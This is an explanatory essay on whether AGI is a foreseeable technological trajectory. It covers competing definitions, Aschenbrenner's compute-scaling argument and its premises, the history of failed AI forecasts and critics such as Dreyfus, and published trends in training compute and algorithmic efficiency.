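# Is AGI a Technological Trajectory or Science Fiction? The Argument and Its Critics

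## What AGI means and what the trajectory claim says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about how to define it more exactly and whether any existing system qualifies. For decades AGI appeared mainly in science fiction and in the work of a small research community. The trajectory claim, now held by many researchers, AI companies and policy bodies, is that they can foresee AGI by extending measured trends, such as growth in the computing power used for AI systems or in their test scores. Some opponents of this claim expect the trends to break, while others expect them to continue without producing general intelligence.

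### Basic terms

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay on AI policy, describes narrow AI as AI that is trained for one task or family of tasks, excels there, and lacks general intelligence. A chess engine, for example, beats every human player but can do nothing else. Generality is separate from level of ability. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article of September 2026, gives the pocket calculator as an example of superhuman but narrow ability, and the first large language models as an example of systems that were general but barely articulate. An AI far above people in nearly every domain would be a superintelligence, which is what some people now mean by AGI.

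A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text and then usually trained further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. The network is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, software feeds in a passage of text with the continuation hidden, and the network outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software then compares this output with the real continuation and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that continuation more probable. After trillions of tokens, the average prediction error, called the loss, is much lower. The parameters normally stay fixed after training.

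Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, argues that predicting the next word is a special task because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. For example, a model will more accurately continue a sentence about a glass bottle falling on concrete if its parameters somehow encode that glass tends to shatter.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each roughly one addition or multiplication. It matters here because outsiders can estimate and chart it. Researchers test the resulting models mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near the maximum, which makes it of little use for telling them apart.

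### Two definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". This is a high bar, since the systems must beat people, not just equal them, and must do so largely unsupervised. But the definition is vague about which work counts, whether physical labour is included, and how much is "most". OpenAI may also have privately agreed to a different test. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), press reports in December 2024 described an agreement with Microsoft under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once it had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026) restated the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but did not offer a new definition.

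*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as any AI system able to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", with no economic criterion. To measure this, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. It takes ten broad abilities from the theory: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each counts for 10 percent of the total score, and 100 percent means AGI.

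On this scale, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 received full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain lists scores only for these two models, not for Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

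The two definitions can give opposite verdicts on the same machine. Suppose a company builds a system that does accounting, programming, legal drafting and most other paid work better than the people who do it now, with no supervision. Its parameters never change after training. Whatever it needs to know about a client, it writes into files, and it reads the files again at the start of every job. Under OpenAI's definition this is AGI. On the test that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, it could still score zero for long-term memory storage, because they want to know whether a system has the underlying ability and are wary of strategies that compensate for lacking it. The system would then stop at 90 percent. (One could argue about whether a good enough filing system *is* a memory. That argument is already one about what AGI requires.)

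A system could also get full marks on the cognitive test and still be unable to do some skilled jobs. It would have the abilities of an educated adult, and most educated adults cannot do a surgeon's or a tax lawyer's job. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this. They write that their subject is human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and they do not offer the score as a predictor of automation.

Many other definitions are in use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, lists eight, including AI that can automate AI research and AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report discloses that language models did the primary drafting and that people directed, checked and revised it. It defines "high-level machine intelligence", a term from expert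 surveys, inconsistently. In the summary the term means machines that outperform people at every task, but in the body it means machines that can do most professions about as well as a typical person. The body also attributes this much weaker definition to a survey that used the stronger one. The report is a useful guide to who disagrees with whom, but its figures need checking against the original studies.

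### Four claims that people confuse with it

Proponents of the trajectory claim think that forecasters now have a series of measurements leading up to AGI. The screenwriters of *2001: A Space Odyssey* had no such series for the computer HAL 9000, which, as Musser recalls, goes into operation on 12 January 1992. The trajectory claim is different from the claims that AGI is possible, near, inevitable or desirable.

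The trajectory claim implies the much weaker claim that AGI is possible, which people can coherently hold on its own. Ben Goertzel, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that in the 1990s people thought you were "a nutcase" if you talked about building thinking machines. He believed in them anyway, with no trend to cite as evidence. Sarma and colleagues report that Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate, also expects human-level AI at some point, though he denies that LLMs of the present kind can reach it.

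The trajectory claim also doesn't imply that AGI is close. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs a million times the computing power of today's best systems. If computing power grows tenfold every year, AGI is six years away. If it grows tenfold every five years, AGI is thirty years away but just as foreseeable. People confuse the two claims because the best-known forecasts from trends happen to have early dates.

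Something foreseeable need not be inevitable either. A chart of training compute records what companies chose to buy, and any forecast drawn from it assumes they will keep buying. AI research has stagnated before, in periods known as "AI winters." Sarma and colleagues think another is plausible and could be caused by a technical plateau, bottlenecks in computing power, tighter credit, public backlash or government regulation. A government that believed the forecast could also intervene to prevent it from coming true.

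Whether AGI is desirable is a separate question, and proponents of a ban can agree entirely with builders of AGI about the trend. *Keep the Future Human* calls in its full title to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence, which assumes that both are achievable. Altman, by contrast, expects AGI to bring widespread flourishing as long as a handful of companies do not end up with power over it.

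The arrival of AGI can also be confused with its effects. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from its deployment in widely used products and from measurable change in the economy or society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The trajectory claim is about the capability, so people who expect AGI to spread slowly through the economy are not critics of the claim, although they often appear on the sceptical side of debates.

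### The argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), that it was "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He wrote that this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph," not in science fiction.

The lines are straight because the graph has a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the vertical axis is a tenfold increase (an "order of magnitude", or OOM) and growth at a constant rate forms a straight line. Aschenbrenner counted these steps for two inputs. The first is physical computing power, which by his reading of public estimates had grown by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. The second is algorithmic efficiency, which improves when better methods let developers reach the same performance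 with less computing. He estimated that this gain was also about threefold a year. He called the product of the two effective compute.

He added a third source of progress, which he called "unhobbling" and could not put on the same scale. It covers changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as having it work through a problem in steps before answering, or giving it a web browser.

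| Source of progress | GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) | Aschenbrenner's expectation, GPT-4 to end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3,000 to 10,000 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10 to 100 times | 10 to 1,000 times, best guess 100 |
| Effective compute (product) | about 30,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 1,000,000 times, best guess 100,000 |
| Unhobbling | raw text predictor to chatbot | chatbot to something like a remote co-worker |

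To get from these numbers to AGI, Aschenbrenner compared models with people. He judged that GPT-2 had roughly the abilities of a preschooler and GPT-4 those of a smart high-school student. If effective compute grew by a similar factor again, he expected another jump of similar size, which would bring models to the level of an expert or beyond. He called the analogy with children highly imperfect, wrote that "the error bars are large", and said progress could stall if developers ran out of text to train on and found no way around the shortage.

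He used "AGI" to mean a system that could fully automate the job of an AI researcher or engineer, which differs from both definitions above. He thought this was enough because automated researchers would then solve whatever problems remained in automating everything else. Trent Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied two months later that the forecast depended on assumptions that needed much closer examination.

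Those assumptions are easier to examine without the dates. In general form, the argument is this:

1. The inputs to AI grow at measurable rates.
2. Capability rises with those inputs in a regular way.
3. The tests used to measure capability track general intelligence.
4. No ability that AGI requires lies beyond what continued progress delivers.

Therefore AGI is foreseeable.

Premises 1 and 2 imply only that measured capability will keep rising as long as the inputs do. Premise 3 connects the measurements to general intelligence. The argument needs premise 4 because a system can keep getting more capable and still lack something essential.

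Premise 1 is the easiest to defend as a statement about the past, since anyone can count chips and money, but the argument also needs it to hold for the future. Similarly, the regularity in premise 2 could hold for the loss, which training directly reduces, but be much looser for the abilities people care about. Aschenbrenner himself called his extrapolation from compute to capability rough and qualitative.

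François Chollet, an AI researcher, has made the main objection to premise 3 since 2019. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises it, benchmarks measure skill, which developers can raise with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. The Turing test, in which a person exchanges text with a human and a machine and guesses which is which, is an example of a disappointing measure. For decades, many people took a pass as a strong sign of AGI. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports that people picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time after five-minute conversations. Leading models at the time still often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry".

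*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a more radical complaint. It argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so matching it would not show generality. The paper favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks, arguing that a list of tasks to perform never ends. Someone who accepts this will find most existing trend lines irrelevant, however steep they are.

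The scores from Hendrycks and colleagues are most instructive for Premise 4. GPT-4's 27 percent and GPT-5's 57 percent are only two points, but a straight line through them reaches 100 percent around 2028 or 2029. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, however, so a straight line for that ability alone stays at zero, and without it the total cannot pass 90 percent. An average can rise steadily while one required component doesn't improve, and a chart of the average doesn't show this.

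In 2024 Aschenbrenner listed the lack of long-term memory among the ways models were still "hobbled", along with their inability to use a computer properly. He thought the raw intelligence was mostly there and engineers would remove such restrictions one by one. A critic sees the same missing ability as evidence that the design is wrong. Much of the dispute over AGI is about which missing abilities engineers can add to current models and which require a different design.

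The argument also depends on what "continued progress" covers. If it means only larger versions of present systems, premise 4 is a strong claim and open to dispute. If it includes every future invention, the premise is nearly trivial, since any possible machine could be built with enough invention. The argument then gives little basis for predicting when AGI will arrive, because inventions do not ordinarily arrive on schedule. Aschenbrenner answered that in this field they more or less do, since individual discoveries look random but total efficiency gains have followed a steady trend for years. That is a fair reply for improvements that make existing methods more efficient, but it is less convincing for a kind of ability that no current method produces, where there is no past rate to extend.

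### Two questions that divide the critics

Sarma and colleagues sort the disagreement into two questions, whether the current trajectory will continue and whether it is headed toward the right destination. Premises 1 and 2 concern the first question, and premises 3 and 4 concern the second.

People who answer yes to both argue that the regularities have held across several orders of magnitude and that nobody has given a principled reason for them to fail at any particular scale. They also see the range of LLM abilities, from medicine to programming, as a sign that the models are acquiring something general. Doubts about whether the trend will continue are mostly practical and concern the supply of training text, chips and money. Someone with these doubts may still think present methods would produce AGI if there were enough of these inputs.

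Other critics doubt that the trajectory leads to AGI, and more input would not remove their doubts. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. He described a system that is "much more compact than us and has read far less than ..." but still learns and reasons better. By that standard, the steep growth in training compute is poor evidence that AGI is approaching, and may even be a sign of inefficient learning. LeCun objects that LLMs lack a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change, used for prediction and planning.

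Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger version of this doubt, in which current systems fall short of AGI and also cannot invent the designs that would reach it. This challenges Aschenbrenner's shortcut through automated research. If it is right, the missing ideas have to come from people, and a chart of computing power is a poor guide to when people will have them.

Higher benchmark scores will not settle whether the current trajectory leads to AGI, because both camps expect scores to keep rising. Sarma and colleagues would instead test whether the gains in models from training runs costing $10 billion or more carry over to tasks unlike those in the training data, to causal reasoning, and to long problems with many steps. They concede that researchers do not yet know how to design such tests, since a model that generalises can give the same answers as one that interpolates very well between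 familiar examples.

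## How AGI went from fiction and failed predictions to forecasts

The trajectory claim is a forecast about a machine nobody has built. Engineers and scientists have made many such forecasts, some of them very good, but AI researchers made several bad ones decades before the present trends began.

### Foreseeing what nobody can build yet

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular nanotechnology, coined the term "exploratory engineering" for designing and analyzing systems that nobody can build yet but that known science allows. The designer gives enough detail for others to check the system against physical law, but leaves open how to manufacture it. Arthur C. Clarke's 1945 proposal to relay radio signals through satellites fits this description. Clarke could calculate the height at which a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, although no rocket of the time could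 put one there. A novelist writing about a faster-than-light ship has no comparable calculation to make. Critics of exploratory engineering answer that even a design that agrees with physics is not evidence that anyone can build the system if there is no path to constructing it.

AGI meets half of this standard. Human brains are physical objects with general intelligence, so most AI researchers conclude that physics allows a machine with the same abilities. But nobody can write down a design for one and check it. People who argue that AGI is a technological trajectory offer a measured trend instead, and in the history of technology such trends have not always been a reliable substitute for a design.

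A forecast can rest on a known mechanism instead of a trend. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read this in the newspaper and soon afterwards worked out how to do it. If some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, the reaction would sustain itself and grow. The idea came partly from fiction, since Szilard had recently read an H. G. Wells novel about atomic bombs, but Szilard added the mechanism that Wells lacked and needed only to find the element. Chemists in Berlin split uranium five years later, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran a reactor in 1942. Rutherford's mistake shows that eminent experts can be wrong about what is coming. Still, nobody has said exactly what is missing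 for general intelligence, as Szilard did for atomic power.

Fusion power had a mechanism too. Fusion powers the Sun, and by 1955 the engineer John Lawson had calculated how hot and dense a plasma must be, and for how long, to yield more energy than it consumes. That year the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Experiments have since improved greatly. In December 2022 an American laser facility got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it, but no power station runs on fusion. Bhabha's forecast was wrong despite known physics, a working example and decades of measured progress.

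Airliner speeds show that a steep trend can end before it reaches a physical limit. The DC-3 of the 1930s cruised at about 300 kilometres an hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 900. Another tripling over the same interval would have meant 2,700 by 1980, and Concorde came fairly close, carrying passengers at about 2,200 from 1976. But supersonic flight burned too much fuel, the United States banned it over land because of the noise, and most passengers preferred a cheap ticket. Concorde retired in 2003, and today's airliners fly about as fast as the 707. Growth in training compute likewise depends on someone continuing to pay for it.

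### What the first researchers predicted

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever, and judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports three other estimates by Good. In 1959 Good estimated that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, give or take a factor of 1.5, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for the explosion of progress he expected such machines to cause. By 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years.

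In 1962, Good argued from evolution that the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because only a million of the billions of years of evolution behind a human baby were spent in human form. He thought matching the baby's latent intelligence would then take more money, and matching a baby Newton's only slightly more than that. The argument is ingenious, but Good gave no measure of how close anyone was to building the first machine.

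Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually quote this from a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960 and shows that the surrounding passage is more modest. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and face-to-face service. It is harder to defend his prediction, in a 1957 talk, that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and compose music that critics would take seriously.

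In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation. Around that time he was advising Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose computer, HAL 9000, was close to what Minsky's colleagues thought they could build by 2001.

The most extravagant prediction of the period is probably not genuine. In 1970, *Life* quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found enough other errors in the article to doubt the quotation, including a reference to Alan Turing as "Ronald". The founders' predictions also didn't represent the whole field. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years,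 and 42 percent later than that. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes that these answers don't look especially optimistic. The deadlines for more than half of the forecasts had passed by 2022, but the 42 percent who expected a longer wait could still be right.

### Dreyfus on first steps

By then, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had explained why he thought the optimists were misreading their own results. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), written for RAND, described a recurring pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty. Machine translation began well with a mechanical dictionary in 1954. Ten years and about $16 million later, no program could reliably choose the right meaning of a word from its context. Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

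Dreyfus's explanation was that the easy and hard tasks required different kinds of thinking. He observed that a chess player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board, guided by a vague awareness of the whole position, and then counts out moves one by one. The programs could only count out moves. That worked for simple games, but in chess the number of continuations grows exponentially, and Dreyfus saw no reason to think that more counting would ever give programs the ability to zero in. He made similar arguments about identifying the essential features of a problem and tolerating ambiguity in language.

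Two researchers of the time had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this mistake the "first-step fallacy". An early success is a first step only if a path leads from it to the goal, and the success does not prove that such a path exists.

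The same two researchers had written that no evidence, argument or theorem had shown an insurmountable hurdle between their programs and human intelligence. Today's proponents defend the trends they cite in much the same way. Dreyfus answered with a parody in which a fifteenth-century alchemist defends the search for the philosopher's stone in nearly the same words. He thought that failing to prove a project impossible was no reason to expect it to succeed. He also noted that people eventually made gold from lead, but only after they gave up alchemy and began working at the level of the atomic nucleus. He was objecting to the researchers' method, so someone who agrees with him can still expect AGI to come from a different one.

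In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, Papert (1968) ridiculed these arguments, including one that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Nearly fifty years later, Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's original paper and found it largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons.

Dreyfus was wrong about chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, largely by examining some 200 million positions a second. He was closer to right about language, where hand-written rules fell short of what their authors hoped. He had quoted Claude Shannon's guess that machines for such problems would need an organisation in which "single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions", which fairly describes a large neural network. But the network runs on the ordinary digital hardware that Dreyfus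 thought was the wrong kind of machine. The first-step objection is therefore strongest when the critic names the missing ability and explains why the present method cannot supply it. A suspicion that there may be some unnamed gap applies equally to technologies that went on to work.

### Funding collapses and a new name

Governments cut funding in stages. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported no foreseeable prospect of useful machine translation of scientific text, and the government cancelled funding for machine translation. In 1973 a report by the mathematician James Lighthill gave the British government grounds to stop supporting AI at all but two universities, and the American defence research agency also cut back. John McCarthy, who had set up Stanford's AI project, said in 1977 that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, which would take "five to 500 years".

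A second boom followed in the 1980s around expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. One configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. Senior researchers feared a repeat of the earlier disappointment and in 1984 introduced the term "AI winter" as a warning, but the winter still came. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mostly about selling narrow programs. If he is right, hardly anyone was forecasting general intelligence at the time, so the episode is weak evidence about such forecasts, although sceptics often count it as the second time that AGI failed to arrive.

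By the 1990s many researchers avoided the phrase "human level" for fear of looking like dreamers. Those who still wanted to build a general intelligence needed a name that set them apart from the makers of speech recognisers and recommendation software. Mark Gubrud had used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 when discussing fully automated military production and operations. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ben Goertzel reintroduced the term around 2002, and its use then spread.

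### Forecasts from hardware

Muehlhauser knew of only three individual predictions of human-level AI published from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. In all three, they extrapolated the growth of computing power to predict when it would match an estimate of the brain's.

The method is to estimate how many operations a second the brain performs, plot how many a given sum buys each year, and find the date when the curve reaches the estimate. In 1988, Moravec estimated ten trillion operations a second, which he expected in a supercomputer by 2010 and in a $1,000 machine by 2030. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 20,000 trillion calculations a second, which he expected $1,000 to buy by about 2019. He expected a computer to pass the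 Turing test by 2029.

These two estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 2,000, or about eleven doublings. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, that difference shifts the forecast date by only about eleven years. Exponential growth therefore limits how much an error in the target changes the date, provided that the brain's computing power is the right target.

The hardware Moravec predicted arrived early. By 2017 a graphics card costing less than $1,000 performed more than ten trillion operations a second, but nobody knew how to give it human-level intelligence. In 2019 a $1,000 computer still had only about a thousandth of the computing power Kurzweil had predicted. His date for a computer passing the Turing test looks more accurate, since GPT-4.5 has already passed a five-minute version, although his public bet requires interviews lasting hours.

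Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, explain the weakness of such forecasts by distinguishing "grind" from "insight". Grind is progress that comes from money and hard work, and people predict it fairly well. Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, is the extreme example, because the efforts of thousands of engineers average out. Insight is a new idea, and mathematicians rarely try to predict when one will solve a famous problem. Forecasters who argue from Moore's law to AI assume that only grind remains. Armstrong and Sotala consider this argument legitimate if forecasters show that no new insight is needed, but complain that they often skip this step.

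### From dismissal to official planning

Well into the 2010s, respected researchers could still dismiss AGI with a comparison. The roboticist Alan Winfield wrote in 2014 that the gulf between modern computing and human-level AI was as wide as the one between current spaceflight and practical faster-than-light travel. A year later Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Winfield's comparison is poor because known physics appears to forbid faster-than-light travel, while humans show that general intelligence is possible. Ng's comparison implies that the problem could become real one day but doesn't deserve attention now.

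In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies current AI systems, publicly changed his mind about how soon machines would be smarter than people. He had thought it would take 30 to 50 years or more, and he now estimated 5 to 20, without much confidence. He was reasoning from a comparison with the brain rather than a chart of trends: GPT-4 seemed to know far more than any one person with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain, which suggested to him that it might have a better way of learning. He also pointed out that many copies of a digital network can each learn something different and pool the results, which people cannot do.

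Policy organisations followed within two or three years. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, an essay from a RAND initiative, Mitre and Predd recall that a decade earlier few people believed AGI would emerge in their lifetime. They also call the threshold for AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable", so it is unclear how anyone would confirm its arrival. Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania centre, commissioned the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) jointly with RAND. Its introduction has no such reservation and treats the approach of AGI as a fact, opening with "As humanity approaches the technological capacity to develop artificial general intelligence".

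*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report by Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, makes the fullest case for governments to take the claim seriously. They define AGI as systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and write that it has "moved from speculation to the centre of political and strategic debate". After reviewing about 300 documents, including forecasts, surveys and data on inputs, they find a plausible window for AGI between 2030 and 2040, "or potentially earlier, though substantial uncertainty remains". They say they are not making a precise prediction, but they conclude that near-term AGI is plausible enough for Europe to plan for.

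Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, had already gone further. In a 2025 speech that Negele and colleagues cite, she recalled that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. That meant 2026, but "approach human reasoning" is vague enough that both enthusiasts and sceptics could claim to have been right.

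Two international reports from 2025 are easy to overstate. One came from an expert panel on AGI that is often described as the UN's, but which reported to a council of former presidents of the General Assembly. It urged the Assembly to hold a special session on AGI, but its report is advice that member states have not adopted as a position. The other, the *International AI Safety Report*, whose writers include experts nominated by some 30 governments, covers "general-purpose AI" and gives no date for AGI. It says progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. This is official recognition that fast progress is possible, which is a weaker claim than the trajectory claim.

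Sarma and colleagues at RAND endorse no AGI forecast. They call the infrastructure for AGI forecasting immature, in part because no AGI forecast has yet come true, so nobody can check which forecasters are reliable. But they see "genuine predictive signal" in trends in compute, investment and scaling. For planning, they suggest treating AGI like a war over Taiwan, which defence ministries prepare for without agreeing on its probability. By that standard, a government can reasonably plan for AGI while thinking it unlikely. The number of policy bodies now discussing AGI is therefore poor evidence that it is coming, particularly as they draw on many of the same forecasts.

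### Has AGI always been twenty years away?

A common objection is that AGI has been twenty years away for as long as people have been predicting it. Most of the evidence comes from Armstrong and Sotala, who took 95 dated predictions made between 1950 and 2012 and reduced each to a single year. They found a cluster of predictions that AGI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts predicted no better than anyone else. This didn't surprise them, because people develop good judgement when they learn quickly whether they were right, and AI forecasters had never had that chance.

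The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was justified, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. As a result, Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with Grace, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the predictor's field. The table shows his percentages beside the median dates from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, which come from an edited version of the same data.

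| Predictor | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups do differ, and the people who had chosen to work on AGI were among the most optimistic. About a third of all predictions fall in the popular range, so the cluster exists but is much weaker than "always" implies. The sample is also narrow. By Muehlhauser's count, about 70 percent of a closely related collection came from the earliest AI scientists, one circle of futurists and a single series of interviews.

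The objection does get real support from a different comparison. According to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, people writing before and after 2000 placed AI at about the same distance from their own time, so the expected date moved back as the years passed. (The six predictions from before 1980 were all nearer than the overall median of 30 years, so the founders really were more optimistic than those who came later.)

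Forecasts that keep placing AGI the same number of years away can be reasonable. Suppose AGI depends on a discovery that has a 3.4 percent chance of happening in any given year. The chance that it still hasn't happened after 20 years is 0.966^20, or about one half. A rational forecaster would therefore give AGI about even odds of arriving within 20 years, and would repeat that forecast every year until the discovery happened. But after several decades of waiting, the forecaster should start to suspect that the true annual chance is lower than 3.4 percent.

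Defenders of present forecasts usually reply that the earlier ones had no measured trend behind them. This is true of Good, who called his date a guess, but Simon and his colleagues believed they were extrapolating. They wrote in 1958 that "only moderate extrapolation is required from the capacities of programs already in existence". Their evidence was programs that played chess poorly, which showed some progress but no rate that anyone could check.

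The reply fails outright for Moravec, Waltz and Kurzweil, because the trend they relied on was real and well measured. They had no measurements of how a machine's abilities depended on its computing power. A better reply is that researchers can now measure how performance changes as computing power grows, so forecasts about the next few years can be proved wrong quickly and publicly. Recent forecasts have also moved closer, whereas a predicted date that is always 20 years away gets one year later every year. But forecasters can all become too optimistic at once, and the measured performance may not track general intelligence.

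## Computing power and scaling laws as evidence

Forecasters can check the first two premises of the argument, about the growth of AI's inputs and its effect on capability, against published measurements.

### Growth in computing power

Most public estimates of training compute come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that derives them from company statements, chip counts and model sizes. Its *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) puts growth for the leading language models at about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. The 90 percent confidence interval for the annual rate is four to six times. In Epoch AI's longer record, which begins in 2010 and includes other kinds of AI, the rate is 4.4 times a year.

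Most of this growth comes from spending. The cost of training runs has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives about 5.2, which is close to the overall growth rate.

The chips also need buildings and electricity. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chips that Epoch uses as a standard unit. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. The biggest sites now draw close to a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and a company can build one in about two years. Outsiders can see sites under construction during that time, so they can base a forecast of computing power for 2028 on those sites as well as on the trend.

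Outsiders know less about the newest models. The largest training run in Epoch's records is Grok 4's, at about 5×10^26 operations; xAI released the model in July 2025. Only press accounts describe the training of GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days, at an estimated cost of $500 million to $1 billion. If we guess that each chip averaged 10^15 useful operations a second, the total would be about 10^27, or twice Grok 4's. Fivefold annual growth would have produced more than six times Grok 4's total by then. But the guess could be wrong by a factor of two or three, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether Astra is on the trend or below it.

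### Algorithmic efficiency

Aschenbrenner assumed that algorithmic efficiency improved about threefold a year, but later estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews studies whose error bars range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. It gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates only about 1.6 times a year when training data and model size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability may fall 60-fold a year. Matching an old model is easier than surpassing it, partly because developers can train on the old model's outputs, so this figure is a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

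A more serious problem for the argument is that the two inputs may not be separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind current LLMs, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient when both were trained with about 10^15 operations, and 26 times more efficient at 3×10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives an advantage of over 20,000 times. Changes like this, whose benefit grows with scale, accounted for 88 percent of the efficiency gains the paper reconstructed at 2023 levels of compute.

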